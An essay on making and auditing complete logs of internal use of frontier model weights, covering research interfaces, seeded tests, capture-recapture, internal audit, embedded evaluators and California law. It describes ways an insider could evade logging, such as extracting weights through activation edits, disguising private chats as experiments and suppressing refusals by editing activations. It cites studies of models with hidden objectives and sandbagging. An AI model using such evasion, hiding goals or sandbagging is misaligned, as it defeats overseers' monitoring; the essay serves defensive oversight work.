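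A request to a service like this must specify the experiment in full, so the service has most of a log entry before it runs anything. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe Garçon, Anthropic's internal research system, as letting researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. Arbitrary code can read files, check the clock or fetch instructions from another machine, so a saved copy of the script might not show what it did. A graph limited to a list of mathematical operations can't do any of these things. Each Garçon user also needs a separate copy of the model, because it isn't safe to run arbitrary code from two users on the same copy. This is expensive because each copy takes tens of chips.

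According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, NDIF's computers are at the University of Illinois, and access is free for researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or collaborator. A diagram in Bau Lab's *NDIF resilient ecosystem* shows several users' code running inside one model with a trillion weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that developers of closed models could adopt NDIF's design. But NDIF runs only models with public weights, so its daily use provides little evidence of how well the design would stop an insider from stealing secret weights.

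### Reading out the weights one column at a time

An interface that returns activations can leak the weights even if it never returns a weights file. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by this matrix:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 1 |

The input (1, 0) gives the output (2, 3), which is the matrix's first column, and the input (0, 1) gives the second column. A researcher who is allowed to edit a layer's input and save its output can therefore recover the whole matrix. A matrix with 16,384 columns takes only 16,384 inputs. Reuel and colleagues cite work showing that even much narrower access leaks information, since a model's raw scores for possible next tokens are enough to work out the width of its layers.

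The developer can't forbid edits without ruling out much of the research, but it can cap how much data each person downloads. At 1 GB a day, copying two terabytes of weights would take about five and a half years. Copying them through edits would also leave thousands of strange requests in the log, each with a single 1 in its input, which software could easily flag. Most experiments can work within such a cap if the server does the calculations and returns only the result. For example, a probe for a layer of width 16,384 is about 33 kilobytes.

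### Fine-tuning services and rooms for outside evaluators

With a hosted fine-tuning service, a user uploads examples and chooses a few settings. The developer's servers train an adapter, store it and return a name she can use in later requests. Every step goes through the developer's systems, so the log can include the examples, the settings and the adapter's hash. Some serving programs can run many adapters on one copy of a model, which keeps the service's costs fairly low.

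The user normally can't change the training algorithm, though, and somebody testing a new way of making models honest may need to. A complete record also doesn't make the resulting model safe, so the developer still has to register each adapter and log its use.

An outside evaluator who needs more could work in a secure room at the developer's office, on a terminal with no outside connection and with her commands and screen recorded. This simple arrangement would suit a few weeks of testing before a release. But the developer controls the recording, and could also read her tests and train its next model to pass them.

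Enclaves might solve this. Reuel and colleagues describe a proposal to combine them with multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without showing one another their inputs. The evaluator could run her tests without having the unencrypted weights. Reuel and colleagues want the system to be easy for the developer to set up, to reveal nothing about the model to the evaluator or about the tests to the developer, and not to weaken security. They found preliminary work on protocols but a lack of applications and established practices. A logged version would also need someone other than the developer to hold the key to the evaluator's entries, because otherwise the developer could read her tests in the log.

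### Does deeper access find more?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that text access isn't enough for safety work. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs but not look inside the model. Reuel and colleagues quote the paper's warning that such tests can "produce misleading results" and do little to help fix the failures they reveal. If text access were enough, developers could refuse every other kind, and the logging problem would be much easier.

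*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access is less risky than deeper access and shows how the system would behave in use. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs deeper access, so the two positions don't conflict much.

In a 2025 experiment reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues asked teams to investigate a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. According to Forethought, the team with only black-box access failed to find it, while all the teams with access to the training data succeeded. One team is a small sample, but Casper and colleagues would have predicted this result.

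This result is weaker evidence that researchers need the weights file. Forethought attributes it to training data access, which a developer can offer through a search tool that logs each query. Forethought recommends that auditors also get access to the model's internals, the training code and its change history. Developers could provide all of this through logged systems too.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the same kind of exercise to models that deliberately do badly on tests. Deeper access is a natural thing to try here, because a model that imitates a weaker one well gives the same answers the weaker one would. Neither experiment appears to have compared a team that had the weights with a team that could do the same things through a logged interface. That comparison would test the first premise directly, and a developer could run it with its own staff.

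### Speed

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching, a standard experiment that copies activations from one run of a model into another, on models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. On a researcher's own machine, loading time rose almost in proportion to the model's size. NDIF's remote servers already had the models loaded, and sending the request added a roughly constant delay. In their setup, NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion weights or more.

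This comparison somewhat overstates the service's advantage, because a researcher who loads a model in the morning and works with it all day waits for it to load only once. But few researchers can keep a frontier model loaded on tens of chips for their own use, so sharing one copy is attractive even without the log.

The developers of vLLM-Lens tested it by generating 1,000 answers from a 30-billion-weight model while collecting activations from one layer. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without collecting activations, but 8 times as fast as the usual research software, nearly 11 times as fast as the then-current version of NNsight, and almost 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, another popular tool. They ran the test on the cluster for which they had optimized vLLM-Lens, and they say that a planned version of NNsight was about as fast on a single chip. On Kimi K2.5, which has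 a trillion weights, vLLM-Lens ran three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations in under four and a half minutes.

This is good evidence that researchers can inspect very large models through a serving program with tolerable overhead. It doesn't show how a logged service would compare with what the big developers' own staff use now, because those developers publish no such figures.

Logging should add little delay. At CORDE's speed, two entries per request would add a total of 43 seconds to the day of a researcher who sends 500 requests. Waiting for approval would delay researchers much more. If new kinds of experiment need a day's review, people will find a way around the service, so approval is better reserved for unusually dangerous models or large exports of data.

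### Logging the program instead of the numbers

An experiment can produce far more data than a conversation. Take a model with 100 layers, each of which passes on 16,384 numbers of two bytes:

100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 3,276,800 bytes

That is about 3.3 megabytes for one token, whose text takes up about four bytes. A 500-token answer would produce 1.6 GB of activations, and about 610,000 tokens would produce as much data as a two-terabyte weights file. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activations on 3 billion tokens, roughly half of English Wikipedia. With the model above, that job would produce nearly 10 petabytes.

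So the log can't keep the activations, but it can keep the program, the input, the random seed and the usual hashes. If 300 researchers each send 200 requests a day and an entry averages 10 KB, the log grows by 600 MB a day. Large datasets can sit in ordinary storage, with only their hashes in the entries, as long as nobody deletes them. The log should also keep any text the model writes, because text takes little space and investigators will usually want it first.

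An investigator who needs the activations can replay the program. Rounding will keep the numbers from matching exactly, but for a single pass through the model they should be close enough to recognize. Replaying a training job may produce a noticeably different adapter, so it makes sense to save finished adapters too. At 8 GB each, a thousand take up 8 terabytes.

Replay also requires the developer to keep the old weights and software that can run them. Reuel and colleagues raise a similar problem for outside researchers, who can't repeat an experiment after a developer has replaced the model. A developer that deletes old checkpoints quickly, to have fewer copies to guard, can no longer replay experiments on them. One solution is to keep an encrypted copy of a checkpoint for as long as someone might want to investigate its use, perhaps two years.

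### Ordinary inference disguised as an experiment

An insider could use a research interface to have a private conversation with the model. The simplest way is to slip their own questions into a large dataset. The log would contain the questions, but someone would have to look through it to find them.

To be more careful, he could submit a harmless prompt and have the program replace it with a different question. The replacement would take less than a kilobyte. The program could then save the numbers from the last layer instead of text, and he could turn them into words on his laptop. He could also edit the activations to suppress the model's refusals, so he wouldn't need a special model. A reviewer who glanced at the entry would see an ordinary prompt and some mathematics.

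The server can make this harder by recording the tokens that actually enter the first layer and the model's most likely next token at each position, which adds a few bytes per token. He could respond by feeding in vectors instead of tokens and scrambling the output after saving what he wanted. The developer could then record the output before any edits, and neither side clearly wins.

But he can't keep his program and input out of the log, and they are enough for an investigator to replay the request, recover the saved numbers and turn them into words, as he did. This is a large improvement on a session with a private copy of the weights, which leaves nothing to replay. The third premise is therefore true for an investigator who already suspects someone, but much less certain for routine review.

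Routine review would have to be mostly automatic. The 300 researchers above send 60,000 requests a day, while Anthropic's staff read about 50 flagged transcripts a week in 2026. Software could compare each program with the researcher's stated project, look for saved values that decode into fluent text, and flag anyone whose experiments produce one token after another. Log entries should include the researcher's original source code as well as the graph, because a graph of several thousand operations is hard to review. The vLLM-Lens developers found NNsight's graphs difficult to debug.

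### Who may read the entries

A research log is a detailed record of unpublished ideas. Some teams also have good reasons to keep work from their colleagues. A team that writes secret tests for a model doesn't want the people who train it to see the questions, and a team that studies biological weapons shouldn't share its prompts with the whole company.

The developer can encrypt each team's log entries with a different key, give reviewers the times, names and sizes, and require two people to open the full text. These rules should only control who can read an entry, and the system should still log every run. Otherwise, an executive could label his own project confidential and use a model without being logged.

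Sharing a model also creates a risk that one team's data will be sent to another by mistake. Serving programs handle many users' tokens in a single pass, so vLLM-Lens has to track which tokens belong to whom before it applies an edit or returns activations. The version of NDIF that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe avoided this risk by running users' experiments one at a time, which wastes capacity. A developer could reasonably share one copy of the model among ordinary projects and give the secretive teams their own.

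### Work that needs a recorded exception

Researchers can already use a logged interface to run text-based evaluations and probes, steer a model by adding vectors to its activations, and fine-tune it by standard methods. Activation patching, gradients and small adapters also work through such an interface, although the public evidence comes from open models and a developer would have to build the service for its own models. Training sparse autoencoders on billions of tokens can run as a logged batch job that keeps the activations on the server, but it requires special engineering. Goodfire says that processing its 3 billion tokens at 100 tokens a second would have taken about a year, so it modified an open-source serving program to run hundreds of times faster.

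That modification is itself work that no list of permitted operations covers, because it changed the code that runs the model. The same is true of adding new kinds of access to vLLM-Lens, which its developers say coding agents can do fairly easily. On a server that releases weight keys only to approved software, each addition would need approval.

| Work | Why a request isn't enough | What can reduce the exposure |
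|---|---|---|
| Writing faster inference code | The code runs the model itself | Develop it on random weights of the same size, then test an approved version on the real ones |
| Adding new research tools to the server | They change what the interface can return | Build them on an open model first |
| New training algorithms | They change the weights in ways a fixed service doesn't offer | Start with small models; review the code before a large run |
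| Finding why a server crashed | The logging software may have crashed too | Reproduce the crash with harmless inputs and random weights |
| Unusual numerical faults | They may appear only with the real weights on a particular chip | Use a single isolated machine with a second engineer present |

For many models, the time and memory needed depend on the size of the matrices and hardly at all on the numbers in them. An engineer can therefore do months of work on speed and memory use with random weights, and needs the real weights only to check that the model's answers are still right.

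For the remaining research, the developer can grant exceptions. An exception should name the person, the model, the machine and the reason, and it should end automatically after a few hours. The machine should have no outside connection, and a separate system should record the commands and the screen. Afterwards the developer wipes the machine's memory. The access log gets an entry when the session opens and another when it closes, so an investigator knows when unrecorded runs could have happened, on which machine, and who could have made them. The log is still incomplete, because the recorded commands and screen may not show every run of the weights.

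Exceptions could become normal, as use of Fujitsu's emergency role did. If a developer with 300 researchers grants six exceptions a week, one person can look at every recording. If it grants a hundred, nobody will, and needing that many means the logged service isn't good enough. The developer should then fix the service, starting with the tasks for which people most often request exceptions.

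## Testing a developer's claim that its log is complete

An auditor normally has no list of real uses to compare with a log, but she can create a short one with seeded tests. Authorized staff run the model at times and by routes she chooses, and she then looks for those runs in the log. Seeded tests can show that a log has gaps, and they can put an upper bound on how many uses through a known route go unlogged.

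### Seeded tests

Suppose she picks 300 runs at random on one route, such as the internal coding assistant, and finds all 300 in the log. If the route loses a share p of its uses at random, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 1% this comes to 4.9%, so she can say with 95% confidence that the route loses less than about 1% of its uses. If one of the 300 tests is missing from the log, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and she has a particular failure to investigate. On a route with ten million uses a day, a 1% loss would still be 100,000 uses a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests with none missing, which is little work if a program sends them.

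The result applies only to the route tested. A developer may load its weights in seven or more kinds of place, from training clusters to a customer's data centre, and each needs its own 300 tests. Spreading 300 tests across all routes in proportion to traffic would probably miss a rarely used one. If one use in 10,000 goes through an old research server that logs nothing, the tests have only a 3% chance of including that server.

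The choice of account matters as much as the choice of route. If the logging software skips one executive's account, tests from a dedicated audit account will all appear in the log and won't reveal the gap. If an auditor instead runs one test from each of 300 accounts, chosen at random from 1,000 staff accounts, she has a 30% chance of including the executive's. Testing all 1,000 would be better and isn't much more work.

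The people who keep the log shouldn't know which uses are tests, or they could add missing entries afterwards. A sensible procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor writes down the planned tests, with a long random number at the end, and gives the developer a hash of the list.
2. Staff carry out the tests, using harmless questions.
3. The developer gives her the latest hash of its chained log.
4. She reveals the list and searches the log for each test, checking the time, the person and the hash of the weights as well as the existence of an entry.

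The first hash stops her from changing the list later, and the second stops the developer from adding entries to the part of the log it has already committed to.

She should also test what happens when logging fails. If she disconnects the log server and the model keeps answering, she has found a way to use the model without creating a log entry, even if the log works well in normal operation.

None of this covers a route she doesn't know about. An engineer with a copy of the weights on a private server will not offer that server for testing, and 300 successes on the coding assistant are no evidence about it.

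### Comparing two records

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. An auditor can use the same method, called capture-recapture, on two records of the same activity. Suppose that over a month the access log has 9,000 sessions on a research cluster, the scheduler's records have 1,000, and 900 sessions are in both. The log contains 90% of the sessions that the scheduler recorded. If it also contains 90% of all sessions, the total is

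N = (9,000 × 1,000) ÷ 900 = 10,000

and 1,000 sessions are missing from the log.

| | In the scheduler's records | Not in the scheduler's records |
|---|---|---|
| In the access log | 900 | 8,100 |
| Not in the access log | 100 | 900 (estimated) |

She can examine only 100 of the missing 1,000, because the other 900 are in neither record. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 9,800 to 10,200 for the total. This narrow range is valid only if the two records are independent, and an insider has strong reason to prevent that.

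If another 500 sessions ran on a machine that neither system covers, the numbers she can see would be the same, so the estimate would still be 10,000, although the true total would be 10,500.

It is worse if one person can edit both records. Say an administrator deletes the 100 scheduler entries that have no match in the log. The scheduler now has 900 entries, all of them shared, and the estimate becomes

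N = (9,000 × 900) ÷ 900 = 9,000

The log now appears complete, though it still lacks 1,000 sessions.

Her estimate can be wrong even if nobody has falsified either record. If planned jobs usually appear in both records and quick interactive sessions in neither, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. If the scheduler mainly covers machines that the log covers badly, the estimate is too high. Missed matches also raise it. If the two systems' clocks disagree and she recognizes only 800 of the 900 shared sessions, she gets 11,250. She also has to count the same thing in both records, since a single scheduler job may contain hundreds of requests.

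Seeded tests can check whether the log and the scheduler are independent records of ordinary use. If the log records 900 of 1,000 tests and the scheduler records 100, about 90 should appear in both if the records are independent. If 99 appear in both, the estimate of total uses will be too low. A third record helps more, especially one that the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's network records or the site's computing and energy totals. But a use that leaves no trace in any of the three would still go undetected.

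The list of mismatches is probably more useful than the estimate. Each of the 100 sessions that only the scheduler recorded has an account, a machine and a time, so she can ask somebody what happened, which she can't do for the estimated 900.

### Internal audit

Whoever runs these tests needs the authority to demand the records. Many large companies give such work to an internal audit department, which reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same for AI developers. It divides the work into audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. The system audits would check whether logging captures the relevant interactions in live operation.

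They use Equifax, a US credit-reporting company that attackers broke into in 2017, to show why documents aren't enough. Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling procedures, but it had left known flaws unrepaired. A developer could likewise have an excellent logging policy and a cluster that nobody had connected to the log.

An outside firm looks more independent than the company's own staff, but it knows the systems less well and needs access to sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. This arrangement suits seeded tests because an outsider can choose the times, routes and accounts without handling the weights.

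High-risk areas typically get an audit once a year, which is not often enough for a log that a single setting can switch off. The fault in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers lasted eleven months, so an annual audit could have missed it for nearly all that time. A weekly test message designed to trigger a warning would probably have exposed it within days. Seeded tests like this one are easy to automate as part of the continuous auditing that Gomez and colleagues discuss, in which software keeps checking between formal reviews.

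Reporting to the board protects auditors from an engineering manager, but much less from a chief executive who dominates the board. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work that raises this problem for founder-led companies. The problem is most serious when auditors are checking the people whose use of a model is hardest to log.

### What the embedded evaluators can see

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies had begun by late November, on quite different terms.

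Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

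Two of these exclusions matter for testing a log. If a staff member used a model through a customer's account, METR couldn't read that conversation. The exclusion of architectural details matters because an auditor needs to know a good deal about the model's architecture to convert logged tokens into chip-hours. Neither exclusion prevents seeded tests.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

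| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Time and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; selected models; OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Access "agreed" with OpenAI; narrower than METR had proposed |
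| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Studying models during training | "Deep access", with few details |

None of these tasks tests whether an access log is complete. METR's study of monitoring comes closest. OpenAI says evaluators receive internal resources such as checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs, so a future evaluator could probably test the log if OpenAI agreed.

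Restrictions on talking to employees may be a bigger obstacle than restrictions on files. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An unlisted server could be one of those blind spots, because the engineer who set it up may be the only person who can mention it, and she may not be on the approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

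A short deadline limits seeded tests less than other work. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and handed much of their analysis to AI agents, whose results often lacked key details or were wrong. A program could run 300 seeded tests in an afternoon, but finding every place that loads the weights would take far longer than six days.

Publication is another point of dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, says that as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval of full reports. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence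 METR found most informative. An Anthropic co-founder said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators.

Redaction should be less of a problem for a log audit. A finding such as "We ran 300 tests on each of nine routes and found all but two" reveals no trade secret, although a list of the routes might help a thief.

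The developers also choose their evaluators. Anthropic's first was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic and a group of evaluators had published a letter opposing significant commercial ties of this kind.

### Employees who know about a gap

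The only evidence of a hidden route may be somebody's knowledge of it, so testing a completeness claim depends partly on whether staff feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but staff may keep quiet either way.

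The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, protects some of these people. It bars developers from punishing "covered" employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, and must not share those reports with any officer or director accused of wrongdoing.

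The act's whistleblower protections cover an employee only if her job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A storage engineer who notices an odd copy of the weights may well not qualify. She keeps her rights under California's general whistleblower law, including the right to report violations of the act, but an unlogged server isn't necessarily a violation. Contractors also use unreleased models, but according to an analysis for the California Legislature, an amendment removed them from the bill's protections.

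### What the law asks about internal use

The California act does cover internal use. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, and how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by people inside or outside the company. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries are confidential.

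The act does not require an access log, so nobody has to check that one is complete. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, but the developer does not have to commission an audit. Most unlogged runs would also not count as incidents that a developer must report. Unauthorized access to the weights qualifies only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so an insider could copy a model and use it secretly for a year without triggering a report on that ground.

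A logging duty could arise indirectly. A large developer must comply with its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer promised in its framework to log every run of the weights, that promise would become enforceable, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in this class. However, a cautious legal department might leave the promise out because it would be enforceable.

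New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also cover internal use. Like the California act, both require developers to carry out plans for managing the risks of internal use and to write reports on their safeguards and the remaining risk, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The institute's summary of the three does not mention a duty to log every use or to test a log, but the summary is short and could have left out a technical requirement.

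The European code comes closer to requiring a check. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies that sign the code must assign responsibility for assessing whether their processes for managing systemic risk are adequate, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. A company could include its log in that assessment, but the code lets it choose who does the work, including its own staff.

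IAPS's guide to internal-use risk reports recommends that developers produce a report whenever they start internal use of a substantially more capable or riskier model, with an argument for why this is safe. It recommends indicators for each pairing of a threat, such as insiders, with one of three risk factors. The indicators most relevant to logging are rough counts of people with each level of access to a model. IAPS intends the insider indicators mainly for confidential filing, which makes sense because a public list of weak points would help people who want to exploit them.

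A regulator could ask for a few more numbers in the same filing: how many seeded tests each route had and how many of them the auditor found, how many scheduler sessions had no matching log entry, and how many places that load the weights had no tests. The last number is the hardest to verify because the developer has to supply it. In California, a materially false answer about how the company manages catastrophic risk could at least lead to a penalty if someone who knew the real number reported it.
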